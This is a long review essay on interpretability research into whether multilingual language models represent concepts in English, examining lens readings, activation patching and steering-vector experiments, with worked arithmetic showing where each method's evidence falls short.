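The argument holds most clearly if the lens is trained on prompts with Chinese answers. If it is trained on ordinary text, most of it English, a fixed shift towards Chinese would make most of its predictions wrong. It could output 花 for the "fleur" prompt only by using information in the hidden state about which language the prompt asks for. So if the tuned lens gave 花 at a layer where the logit lens gave "flower", we would know that the state already contained the target language in a form that a simple linear map can extract.

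Some experimental evidence supports Wendler and colleagues' worry. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared several lenses on prompts where the model has to work out an intermediate step that it never writes down. In these tests, the tuned lens tended to show the answer and miss the intermediate step, which made it less useful for this purpose than the plain logit lens.

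### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is meant to correct for differences between layers without training on the output. Anthropic announced the work in *A global workspace in language models* on 6 July 2026. The main experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models.

The idea is to measure what a hidden state tends to make the model say. If one changes the state at position $t$ slightly, the final-layer states at that position and all later ones change as well. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes how each entry of a final state responds to each entry of the earlier one. The researchers average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts from text similar to pretraining data:

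$$J_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(\text{final})}}{\partial h_t^{(j)}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

They then multiply the hidden state by $J_j$ and apply the usual final steps:

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}\left(W \, \text{norm}\left(J_j h^{(j)}\right)\right)$$

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_j$ is the identity matrix. The two methods agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens produces readable words where the logit lens often doesn't. In roughly the first third of the model, though, the Jacobian lens also produces mostly noise.

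Nobody trains the Jacobian lens to reproduce the output, so there is no particular reason it would hide an English step. But its averaging could make one appear where none exists. Suppose a change along the flower concept raises the score of "flower" by 1 in English contexts and the score of 花 by 1 in Chinese contexts. If 900 of the 1,000 prompts are English and 100 are Chinese, the average effect is 0.9 for "flower" and 0.1 for 花. A state with a concept entry of 5 and no language then gets scores of 4.5 and 0.5, and the lens gives "flower" a probability of 98 per cent.

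The numbers are invented, but text similar to pretraining data is probably mostly English. The researchers varied the number of prompts, among other choices, and report that their results changed little. Addressing this concern would require varying the language of the prompts. If a Jacobian lens built only from Chinese text still gave English readings, that would be much better evidence.

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens captures only a small part of each state. When the researchers approximated hidden states with small sets of the lens's word vectors, these never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation. The lens can identify only concepts with single-token names, which probably favours English as well.

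In the paper's clearest test across languages, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside 大. When the researchers swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" in the hidden states, the answer changed to 长 ("long"). They conclude that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately represents the language of its answer.

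This is stronger evidence than a reading alone, because the change affected what the model wrote. It shows that the model uses the directions that the lens labels "big" and "long". Whether those directions are English is another question, and the arithmetic of the exchange suggests that it can't answer it. If $v_s$ is the lens vector for the original word, $v_t$ the vector for its replacement, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ the amounts of each in the state, the exchange gives

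$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

The exchange adds only a multiple of the difference between the two vectors to the state, so anything they share cancels out, including whatever marks both as English. For example, suppose a state has three entries, for "big", "long" and language, and the vector for "big" is (1, 0, 0.5) while the one for "long" is (0, 1, 0.5). The exchange then turns a language-neutral state of (5, 0, 0) into (0, 5, 0), replacing one concept with the other and leaving the language entry at zero. A model with language-agnostic concepts could therefore write 长 after the exchange just as easily as a model that thinks in English.

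A comparison with the Chinese vectors for 大 and 长 at the same layers would be more informative. If swapping them worked as well as swapping the English pair, the concepts would seem to belong to no language. A clear advantage for the English pair would support the English-centred view, though the Chinese vectors might also perform worse because the lens estimates them from less text.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests caution about readings that name a language. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states of the question that followed. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote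 fluent Spanish, and it could still detect when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Across eight passages, the name of the passage's language appeared about equally often in the readings for all of these tasks, but it affected only some of them.

So a model can handle text in a language without relying on the representation that the lens decodes as that language's name. In the antonym example, the representation decoded as "Chinese" may not be what makes the model answer in Chinese. The researchers could test this by replacing it with the representation for "French" and checking whether the answer becomes "grand".

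### Chinese readings from English audio

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, a study from August 2026, found that a model's middle layers often read as Chinese, although preparing an English answer to an English question should require no other language. The researchers gave Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts audio, English recordings and written English questions, and applied the logit lens at the positions that hold the sound. Across 948 recordings and more than 860,000 combinations of layer and position from the middle of the network, 52.6 per cent of the leading readings that were real words were English and 38.5 per cent were Chinese. No other language exceeded 4.3 per cent.

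For one music clip, the lens showed the word for "music" in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The researchers see this as a sign that the model represents the concept in a way that isn't tied to any one language.

The lens's readings depend on what is in the recording, so a general bias towards common Chinese tokens can't explain them. With such a bias alone, the Chinese word for "music" should appear about equally often whatever the recording. It was the top reading somewhere on 30 per cent of music clips but on only 6 per cent of the 610 others. Chinese words for "bird" were 9 to 20 times as common on recordings of birdsong as elsewhere.

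But an advantage like the one in case A would pass this test. Suppose the roles of the two languages were reversed, so that the Chinese word for "music" had the vector (1, −0.5) and the English word (0.7, 0.5). On a music clip, a language-neutral state of (5, 0) would score 5 for Chinese and 3.5 for English. On a recording of a train, the music entry would be zero, so both words would score zero. The Chinese reading would then appear only with music, although the state is no more Chinese than English. The researchers' own conclusion requires something like this, since a concept without a language can read as Chinese only if a Chinese token happens to lie nearest.

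Several languages may also appear at once because of the token vectors. If the vectors for "music" and "música" are similar, any state that scores high for one will score fairly high for the other. The researchers checked for this problem with words linked by association, such as "skiing" on a skateboard recording. Five of six such words were not among the 100 nearest neighbours of the word that seemed to prompt them. The check matters more for translations, which are more likely than associated words to be close neighbours.

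The 38.5 per cent figure is harder to defend than the music result. Only 4 to 30 per cent of the audio positions contained the relevant concept in the middle layers, and the researchers say that a randomly chosen position often reads as noise. The overall count includes any real word, even one unrelated to the recording. Much of the Chinese could therefore come from positions where the lens picked up nothing meaningful, and a control based on music and birds doesn't cover those.

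For another purpose, the researchers had already replaced the recordings with silence and kept the written questions unchanged. Counting the languages in those runs would be a better test. If nearly 40 per cent of the readings were still Chinese, the figure would describe the model's default readings and have little to do with the recordings. The researchers could also count only the readings that name the sound in the recording.

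Even with these doubts, the music clips are hard to explain if a lens reading is a step in translation. The question and the expected answer were both in English, so the model had nothing to translate into or out of Chinese. Yet a Chinese word was the top reading at some point on almost a third of the clips. If Chinese can appear there without translation, "flower" can also appear between "fleur" and 花 without it.

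## Moving hidden states from one prompt to another

A lens reads a hidden state without changing the model's computation, so finding "flower" in that state can't show what the later layers do with it. To test this, Dumas and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) moved hidden states from one translation prompt to another in Llama-2-7B and recorded the model's output.

### The output language arrives before the word

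In the first experiment, the donor prompt asks for a translation of a word such as "book" from German into Italian, and the receiving prompt asks for a translation of a word such as "lemon" from French into Chinese. Both prompts give five solved examples and end with an opening quotation mark, as in the "fleur" test. The researchers patched the state at this quotation mark, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts covering 41 donor concepts and 38 receiving concepts.

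| Layer of the patch | Typical answer | Language of the answer | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Chinese, as the receiving prompt asks | lemon |
| 12 to about 16 | "limone" | Italian, from the donor | lemon |
| about 16 to 31 | "libro" | Italian, from the donor | book, from the donor |

The model outputs "limone", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. By layer 12, the donor prompt's hidden state encodes Italian as the output language but not yet the concept "book". The receiving prompt still has the French word for "lemon" at an earlier position, so the model gets the concept from that word and writes it in Italian.

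Up to layer 11, the state at the quotation mark seems to contain nothing about the translation and apparently only marks where an answer belongs. The researchers built donor prompts from random words in random languages, so the model had no task to infer, and patching in states from these prompts at those layers still did no harm.

In the lens readings of Llama-2, English appears only around the middle of the network, so the state probably already contains the request for Chinese when the lens shows "flower". This counts against a simple sequence in which the model finds the English word and only then determines which language to write. But the state could still hold an English word together with the request for Chinese, and the last layers could then translate the word.

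Dumas and colleagues also ran a patchscope, pasting the German-to-Italian state into a prompt unrelated to translation, where the model just repeats what it is given. From layer 16, the model could name the donor's concept in Italian, so by then the state itself contains both the concept of a book and the request for Italian. This test can't show whether the concept is represented in English at layer 16, because the remaining layers still run after the patch and could turn "book" into "libro".

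The order is less distinct in other models. Mixed answers like "limone" were less probable in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

### Averaging a concept over five language pairs

Dumas and colleagues consider two hypotheses, that concept and language are independent and that they are entangled. Both fit the result that the language is determined in earlier layers than the concept. For ten languages, independence would require ten processes for putting concepts into words, one for each output language. Entanglement would require 90 processes, one for each pair of different input and output languages.

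To prepare the test, the researchers moved the patch from the quotation mark to the last token of the word that the model has to translate. They replaced the state there after layer $j$ and after every later layer, because the quotation mark collects the concept over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. With a German-to-Italian donor, the model now wrote 书, the Chinese for "book", with high probability as long as the replacement began by layer 15. Both hypotheses allow this result. They differ once the donor is an average:

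1. Write five prompts that ask for a translation of "book", each with a different language pair. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean.
2. Run the model on each prompt $S_i$ and save the states $h^{(\alpha)}(S_i)$ at the last token of the word for "book".
3. Average them separately for each layer $\alpha$ from $j$ to the last layer $L$.
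4. Paste the averages into the French-to-Chinese prompt, over the states at the last token of the French word for "lemon", and read the probability of 书.

The patch is

$$h^{(\alpha)}(T) \leftarrow \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h^{(\alpha)}(S_i), \qquad \alpha = j, \ldots, L$$

where $T$ is the receiving prompt. Under entanglement, the probability of 书 should fall. Instead it rose above the level reached with the single donor. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. The model may connect the word to the right concept poorly in one language, and the other four then outvote it.

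Averaging alone might have caused the gain by reducing the influence of the particular solved examples in each prompt. To test this, the researchers averaged hidden states from five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their examples. The probability didn't rise, so the gain depends on having different languages. They also found the gain in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B.

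An averaged state also works when the answer is longer than a word. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B a list of words with dictionary definitions, patched the average into the last word, and let the model write its definition. They then used a separate language model to measure how similar the result was to definitions in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. The definitions scored about as well as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself, or better. Donor states from translation prompts worked about as well as those from other definition prompts, so the model seems to represent the concept in much the same way for both tasks.

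These results cover only simple concepts, drawn from a list of 200 words for things one can picture. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They didn't test concepts that belong to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. They also allow that concept and language could be entangled in subtler ways than their test can detect.

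### What averaging can exclude

The test is slightly weakened because Chinese is both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. Even if the five states for "book" were specific to their languages, with equal lengths and at right angles to one another, their average would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with the Chinese state. The model might be able to decode 书 from this Chinese component, which the single German donor would lack. The researchers repeated the test with other languages, but a cleaner version would leave the receiving prompt's languages out of the average.

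A larger gap is that an English-centred space should pass the test as well. None of the five pairs includes English, but suppose that by the middle layers the model has turned all five input words into the same English-like state $e$, each with an error $\varepsilon_i$ of its own. The average is then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(e + \varepsilon_i) = e + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\varepsilon_i$$

The English-like state remains intact. If the errors are independent and of similar size, their average is only about 45 per cent as large as a single error, so the model should do better with the averaged state, as it did. The German-to-Italian control fits too, because five prompts in one language would share that language's error. The formula allows $e$ to be English but does not require it.

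The averaging test is good evidence that models don't represent each concept separately in each language, but it can't show whether the representation the languages share is English.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction (2025)* reports a narrower transplant, which moves only the outputs of attention heads that copy word meanings, rather than a whole hidden state. When these outputs are moved from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7B writes the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. The effect is strongest with 80 heads. What the heads pass on evidently doesn't fix the language of the answer, but an English-like state would behave the same way, so this experiment also can't rule one out.

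English words with two senses, like "spring", could help separate the two accounts here too. French, Spanish and Chinese all have different words for a fingernail and a metal nail. One could average the hidden states for "fingernail" across French, Spanish and other languages that make this distinction, then insert the result into a prompt that asks for a Chinese word. If the model sometimes wrote the Chinese word for a metal nail, that would suggest it was working through English. Finding no such mistakes would be weaker evidence against this, since a model could have separate English-like states for the two senses.

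Earlier studies give reason to expect some confusions of this kind. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs (2026)* reviews studies in which multilingual models often defaulted to a word's English sense. However, those studies examined what the models wrote, and a bias in the output could arise at any layer.

One could also remove the English part of a donor state and test whether patching in the rest still works. This requires knowing which part is English. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)*, a study of such removals, points out that the existing patching results don't show that a few language directions contain everything about language. The test would be hard to interpret without this knowledge, because a patch could succeed because some English remained or fail because the removal also damaged the concept.

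### English donors against other donors

The most direct test would compare an English donor with a donor from another language. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest published experiment in *When Meanings Meet*. They patched EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, at 26 points during its training. English made up half of the text for the first 90 per cent of training and 32.5 per cent after that.

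Their averages exclude English and both languages of the receiving prompt. For translation from French into English, for example, that leaves 42 language pairs. Excluding the receiving prompt's languages mostly removes the problem with Chinese, although Cantonese stays in the average when the answer is in Mandarin. The model had no Cantonese in its training data, yet it translates Cantonese words fairly well, presumably because so many resemble Mandarin ones. Russian answers don't have this problem. The researchers also required the whole word to be right, because a correct first token can begin a wrong word, as "organ" begins "organizer".

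The patches worked from early in training, and for most language pairs they were at least as accurate as ordinary translation. For comparison, the researchers used a donor prompt entirely in English, in which the model copies a word such as "curtain". When the answer was in English, this donor did best at first, and the average did nearly as well. When the answer was in Chinese or Russian, the English donor did no better than the average and sometimes worse.

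If EuroLLM's shared space were English, a state from an English word should work at least as well as a mixture of Spanish, Polish and Finnish ones. The result therefore counts against an English-centred space in this model, but the comparison is uneven. The English donor is a single state, while the mixture is an average over dozens of pairs, and Dumas and colleagues had already found that averaging over languages helps by itself.

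The copying task may also weaken the English donor. When the model translated normally from English into Chinese or Russian, it was at least as accurate as with any patch. English words are therefore good starting points, and something may get lost when the model only copies them in the donor prompt. A fairer test would take states for English words from prompts where the model translates them into several languages, and compare their average with an average over the same number of states for French words.

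Körner and colleagues ran the same comparison on OLMo-2-7B, which was trained on an English corpus with only stray text in other languages. The English donor was generally better than the average, most clearly early in training. The difference was much smaller in EuroLLM and Apertus-8B. They tested OLMo-2 and Apertus only with English answers, which give an English donor an obvious advantage. But that advantage is the same for all three models, so the contrast between them suggests that the special position of English depends on the training data. Lens readings of other models suggested the same.

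The researchers also read the answers and had native speakers label the mistakes. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model could translate it as "avocado", but with a patch averaged over other languages it wrote "attorney", the expected answer. Those languages have separate words for the two meanings, so the average keeps only the "lawyer" meaning. Patching also stopped the model from copying French "tour" where the right answer was "tower". Some of the gain from averaging therefore comes from choosing the expected sense or copying less, and doesn't show that the average represents the concept better.

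*Separating Syntax from Language (2026)* reports that English was also unusual when single attention heads were patched in Llama and Aya-Expanse. It had less influence on the output probabilities than one would expect, both as the donor prompt's target language and as the receiving prompt's. The paper tentatively suggests that English representations of meaning are more neutral than those of other languages. If so, the English-centred and language-agnostic views are hard to separate even in principle, because the model's English representations would also be its most language-neutral ones.

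### Facts: the relation, the language, the answer

Translation prompts always pose the same kind of task, whereas factual questions can ask about different relations, such as a country's capital or its official language. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used factual questions to follow three pieces of information: the relation, the output language and the answer. They patched the state at the last token of the prompt in XGLM-7.5B and EuroLLM-9B, which have the same general design as Llama, and in mT5-xl, which processes the prompt with one stack of layers and generates the output with another. They used only facts that the model got right.

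For example, a donor prompt begins "France's capital is" and the receiving prompt asks in Spanish for the official language of France. If the patch makes the model write "París", with the Spanish accent, the donor has supplied the relation but not the language. EuroLLM gave such answers in 41.7 per cent of the Spanish cases, 61.7 per cent of the Russian and 71.4 per cent of the Korean. The opposite result, with the donor supplying English but not the relation, never exceeded 10 per cent in EuroLLM. So the relation reaches the last token before the output language does.

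To test whether the answer is set before or after the language, the researchers kept the relation the same and changed the country. They patched hidden states from the English prompt "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany. An English "Berlin" means that the donor prompt has supplied the language but not yet the answer, while "París" would mean that the answer came first. EuroLLM gave the receiving prompt's answer in English in 63.5 per cent of the Russian cases and 65.7 per cent of the Arabic ones. For every language, it gave the donor's answer in the receiving prompt's language in fewer than 7 per cent of cases.

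Dumas and colleagues say that this order is the opposite of the one they found, and Fierro and colleagues also stress the difference. The two orders are opposite only if the relation counts as content. Both prompts in the translation experiment ask for a translation, so patching can't show when the model identifies that part of the task. The answer comes after the language in both studies, so both results fit a sequence in which the model identifies the task, then the output language, then the answer. *Separating Syntax from Language* reports a similar order for mGPT, another multilingual model, which determines the word order of a phrase before its language and content.

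In mT5, the relation and the language arrived in about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this is because all of mT5's decoder layers have access to the encoder's final representation of the prompt, whereas a model like EuroLLM has to retrieve each piece of information when it becomes available. The order may therefore result from the architecture and have little to do with languages.

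All the donors were English. In the middle layers, replacing the receiving prompt's state with an English state for the same relation often did little harm, and in some languages it made the right answer more probable. This could mean that the model represents relations best in English, or simply that it processes English questions better. Donors in Spanish or Russian would help distinguish these explanations.

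*Paths Not Taken (2025)* gives English a larger role. It proposes that the model recalls the fact through an English-centred mechanism and converts the answer into the output language in late layers. The patching results are evidence against one version of this account, in which the model retrieves the answer before it represents which language to use. They don't rule out a version in which the model already represents the request for Spanish while it retrieves "Germany" or "Berlin" in English.

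### An early switch to English

*Language Defaults Before Content* extends patching from words and facts to whole sentences, and finds an order that at first seems to conflict with the other findings. The researchers had Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, translate the same sentences in different directions. For each comparison, they chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the hidden state from the end of the prompt for the good direction, just before the translation begins, into the prompt for the bad direction.

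Their most useful addition is a set of control donors. Besides the state for the same sentence, they used the state for a different sentence, the average state over all sentences, and the average difference between good and bad prompts, which they added to the existing state. If the state for a different sentence works just as well, the effect can't depend on what the sentence says.

At layer 16, all four donors switched the output to English. Across six comparisons in which the good prompt asked for English, patches before layer 15 had almost no effect. From layer 15 to layer 16, the output's chrF++ score, which measures overlap in characters and words with the English reference translation, rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with the right sentence and from 7.8 to 28.5 with a wrong one. Between 68 and 94 per cent of the outputs were in English.

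The content of the sentence began to matter one layer later. When both prompts asked for the same language, the right donor's lead over a wrong one grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17. The same happened with multiple-choice questions about short texts, which the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the right donor, accuracy rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. With a donor from a different question, it stayed near 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

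Most other languages transferred less often than English, and only from about layers 22 to 24. The table shows the layer at which each stage began in the three models.

| Model | Layers in total | Switch to English | Content | Other target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the change to English was gradual, over layers 10 to 13. The last column comes from pairs of closely related languages: Swedish and Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian), and Russian and Ukrainian.

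The paper concludes that the models first adopt English as a default and settle on the real target language much later. But the donor prompts in these six comparisons asked for English. When a state from one of these prompts makes the model write English, it shows that the request is encoded by layer 16, but not that a prompt asking for Russian also passes through English. The evidence for a default is that requests for other languages seem to appear in the hidden states later than requests for English. A direct test would paste the layer-16 state from a prompt that asks for Russian into a prompt with no language instruction and check whether the model writes English.

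Patching at layer 24 turned at most 12 per cent of Nynorsk outputs into Swedish and 8 per cent of Ukrainian ones into Russian. These low transfer rates for related languages may partly reflect the method. The researchers patched one state, at one layer, and only for the first token of the output. After an English first word, the model is very unlikely to continue in Chinese. But Swedish and Nynorsk sentences often begin with the same word, and from the second token on the model can again use the prompt, which still specifies Nynorsk. The researchers warn that a failed patch doesn't show that the information is missing from the model.

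This makes the three studies easier to reconcile. Dumas and colleagues transferred Italian into a Chinese prompt, and Fierro and colleagues always transferred English. *Language Defaults Before Content* puts English in an early group with other widely used Latin-script languages, so both earlier studies may have tested languages that arrive early. Their finding that language comes before the answer might not hold for a Chinese donor and an Italian receiving prompt, a combination nobody seems to have tested.

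The researchers also had little success describing the switch to English in finer detail. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a small number of features. In Gemma, the 50 most relevant features captured only about half of the English direction at layers 15 and 16. Adding or removing features whose language the researchers had checked produced English in at most 5 per cent of outputs, while moving whole states produced it in 76 to 97 per cent. Between Swedish and Nynorsk, 50 features captured more than 90 per cent of the difference, but changing them didn't change the output language.

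### English function words in the lens

The researchers also applied the logit lens to their prompts and added up the probability of Latin-script tokens and of English function words such as articles and prepositions. For translation from English into Nynorsk, Latin-script tokens had about half of the probability up to layer 15, 81 per cent at layer 17 and 94 per cent at layer 19. English function words rose from 1.2 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by layer 33. For translation into Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5 to 10 per cent until layer 23 and then rose to 97 per cent.

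So the lens and patching results both show Cyrillic appearing late. They match less closely on English, because the rise at layers 16 and 17 is mainly in the Latin alphabet, which Nynorsk also uses. The English words themselves peak six layers after the switch seen in the patching results.

*Language Defaults Before Content* and Schut and colleagues measure different things, although their results on function words seem to contradict each other. The former reports a peak of 47 per cent for English function words. Schut and colleagues found that words like "du" and "Le" seldom had an English reading, and concluded that function words do not pass through English. They looked for an English equivalent of each word the model wrote, at that word's position. *Language Defaults Before Content* counts any English function word at the start of a translation, even if it matches nothing in the output.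 Many English sentences begin with "The" or "In", so a state that leans towards an English sentence will show such words there. Norwegian usually attaches "the" to the end of the noun, so an English "The" at this position may have no counterpart in the output, and only *Language Defaults Before Content* would count it.

The source text in this example is also English, so the model may be close to copying the first word of the sentence it has just read, which has nothing to do with translating through English. Differences between models could also matter, because Schut and colleagues report the gap between content words and function words for Llama and Aya, while these lens figures come from Gemma.

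A Dutch-to-French translation would avoid most of these problems. One could read the lens at each "de" and "le" in the middle of a sentence and count English only where it matches the word the model writes. In the single-word patching experiments, Körner and colleagues used only nouns and Dumas and colleagues used words for things one can picture, so their evidence for a shared space doesn't extend to articles and prepositions.

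## Steering a model with English and non-English vectors

Steering adds a multiple $\gamma$ of a vector to a hidden state, whereas patching replaces the state with another. The vector can be, for example, the state for "love" minus the state for "hate". Both words are English and name a strong feeling, so the subtraction removes most of what they share and leaves mainly the difference between love and hate.

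*Activation Addition*, which describes this method, uses the prompt "I hate you because" as an example. Without steering, the model continued with an insult. With the love vector, it wrote that the other person was beautiful and that the speaker wanted to be with them forever.

A vector from two words is crude. For most topics, researchers take the difference between sentences that contain the topic and sentences that don't.

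### English vectors in Dutch, French, German and Chinese sentences

Schut and colleagues built topic vectors for the 72 words in their dataset. For each word in each of five languages (English and the four above), they used ten sentences to build the vector and ten sentence openings to test it. They subtracted the opposite for words that naturally have one, like "good", and a general set of sentences for words that don't, like "thermodynamics". Each opening had to have more than one plausible continuation. "She took a" is suitable because it can continue with "bus" or "walk", but "He went to the bank to withdraw" is not, because it leads to "money" without any steering.

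The researchers added a second vector for the output language, such as the state for Dutch minus the state for English. Using five held-out words, they set $\gamma$ to 5 for the topic vector and 10 for the language vector. They tried many layers and reported results for the best ones. They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and didn't turn into stuttering or nonsense.

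English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language and could be steered with vectors built from that language. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. The paper shows the success rates for its four models only in bar charts, so the ranking of the languages is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

The language of the vector affects steering, which it shouldn't in a universal space, so Schut and colleagues conclude that the models select topic words in English and translate them later.

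The English advantage is more impressive because topic vectors seem to keep some trace of the language they came from. Vectors for the same topic from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and adding the corresponding language vectors made them more similar. The trace of English should make an English vector less effective in a Dutch sentence, although the Dutch language vector may offset it.

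### Unequal vectors in a universal space

The argument works only if ten Dutch sentences give as accurate a vector as ten English ones. Suppose the space really is universal, so that a topic has one direction $c$ whatever the language. A vector estimated from $n$ sentences will still contain some error. If the error from a single sentence is $s$ times as long as $c$, and the errors are independent and at right angles to $c$, the estimate $\hat v$ has a cosine with the true direction of

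$$\cos(\hat v, c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/n}}$$

As an invented example, suppose $s$ is 1 for English and 2 for Dutch because the model reads Dutch less well. With ten sentences in each language, the cosines are 0.95 and 0.85. If the two vectors have equal length, the English one pushes the model about an eighth further towards the topic than the Dutch one, even in a Dutch sentence. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.81, close to what Schut and colleagues measured. A space without any preference for English could therefore produce both the unequal steering and the imperfect similarity.

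At least part of the difference between the vectors is systematic, because random errors wouldn't shrink when one adds a language vector. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) also reports that a steering vector transfers better between languages whose representations are similar. A strictly universal space wouldn't have such differences in distance between languages. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because Schut and colleagues found that the English vector worked better on Dutch text than the Dutch vector did.

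Several features of this dataset should make its English vectors cleaner. Its word list is built around English words, some of which have no neat equivalent in other languages. For "serendipity", the Dutch sentences use words for chance or coincidence, and the German ones use two words, "glücklicher Zufall". The example sentences for "animal" also aren't translations of one another. The English one is about the variety of species in a zoo, while the Dutch one is about a farm and uses the word for a pet. English words also take fewer tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, the words on the list average 1.4 tokens in English and 2.1 in Dutch, so the model more often has to assemble the Dutch word over several positions.

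Schut and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their dataset is equally steerable in all five languages. This claim concerns the openings more than the accuracy of the vectors. Their formula also doesn't scale the vectors to the same length, so if English vectors were longer, the same $\gamma$ would steer the model more strongly with them.

Researchers could measure a vector's accuracy by building it twice, from separate sets of sentences in the same language, and comparing the results. In the invented example, two English vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.91, and two Dutch ones only 0.71. Using 40 Dutch sentences instead of ten would make the Dutch vector as accurate as the English one. If English vectors still steered the model better after this correction, and with vectors of equal length, the English-centred view would have much better support.

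Repeating the experiment on a model trained mostly on Chinese could show that the advantage belongs to the dominant training language and not to English as such, but it would not show why. If Chinese vectors steered the model best, the reason could be that it thinks in Chinese. But the model presumably also processes Chinese text best, so cleaner vectors would explain the result equally well.

### Sentiment, sums, code and images

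Wu and colleagues also steered with English and non-English vectors, but interpreted similar effects as support for a shared space. They had Llama-3 continue 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese reviews, and tried to make the continuations more positive or more negative. The vectors came from "Good" minus "Bad", "Bueno" minus "Malo", and 好 minus 坏, or the reverse. A separate model then scored the sentiment of the continuations, giving more positive text higher scores.

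| Text and intended change | No steering | Vector from the text's language | English vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, more positive | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Spanish, more negative | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Chinese, more positive | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.179 |
| Chinese, more negative | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 |

Wu and colleagues describe the English vectors as similarly effective, but I would be more cautious because the effects are small. In Llama-3, the English vector never moved the average sentiment score by more than 0.017, while the standard deviation across ten runs was between 0.022 and 0.035. The vector from the text's own language had the larger effect in three of the four cases, and in the fourth it moved the sentiment the wrong way. These figures show no advantage for English. In Llama-2, the English vector did clearly better in one case, lowering the score of Spanish continuations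 from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish vector lowered it only to 0.143.

The interventions outside human language had much larger effects. For sums, Wu and colleagues tried to make the model write 2 instead of 3 in equations such as "4=1+3". They did this by adding the difference between the states for two English number words at the plus sign. They counted this as a success only if the model then repaired the equation by adding 1, giving "4=1+2+1". At the best strength, this happened in more than 90 per cent of 846 equations. The model evidently used the changed value in what it wrote next, rather than just replacing one numeral with another.

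The code experiment used Python's "range" function, which accepts either an end point alone or a start and an end. Adding the token vector for "start" minus the one for "end" made Llama-2 write the two-argument form in up to 67 per cent of 159 cases. In Chameleon, a model that also processes images, the hidden states for one of two coloured areas were replaced with a vector made from English colour words. The model then named the new colour, and still named the untouched one correctly, in over 80 per cent of cases at the best layer. In SALMONN, an audio model, vectors made from English animal names shifted the model's answers about whether a recorded animal was a mammal.

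These four experiments show that vectors taken from English words affect how the models process sums, programs, pictures and sounds. They can't show whether English works better than another language, because they didn't test vectors from any other language. If vectors from French "trois" and "deux" changed the sums just as reliably, the number vectors would seem not to be specific to any language.

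### Vectors of equal length from six languages

In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed one difference between vectors by scaling them all to the same length, and applied them with the same strength. They steered four models towards idiom, metaphor, irony or sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Most vectors were built from up to 500 figurative examples and an equal number of plain image captions. The models then continued new captions, and another language model judged whether the result contained the intended figure of speech.

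The researchers compared each language's own vector with vectors from the other languages, applied individually or as an average. The table shows the percentage of English continuations with the intended figure of speech.

| Model | No steering | English vector | Other languages, one at a time | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.6 | 25.6 | 26.2 | 31.5 |
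| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1 | 23.2 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 19.8 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 23.3 |

When the output was English, the average of the other languages' vectors worked better than the English vector in all four models. Averaging reduces errors, which gives the averaged vector an advantage, but single vectors from other languages also beat the English one in three models. These results are evidence against the models making these choices in an English-centred space, because English output should then be the most favourable case for the English vector.

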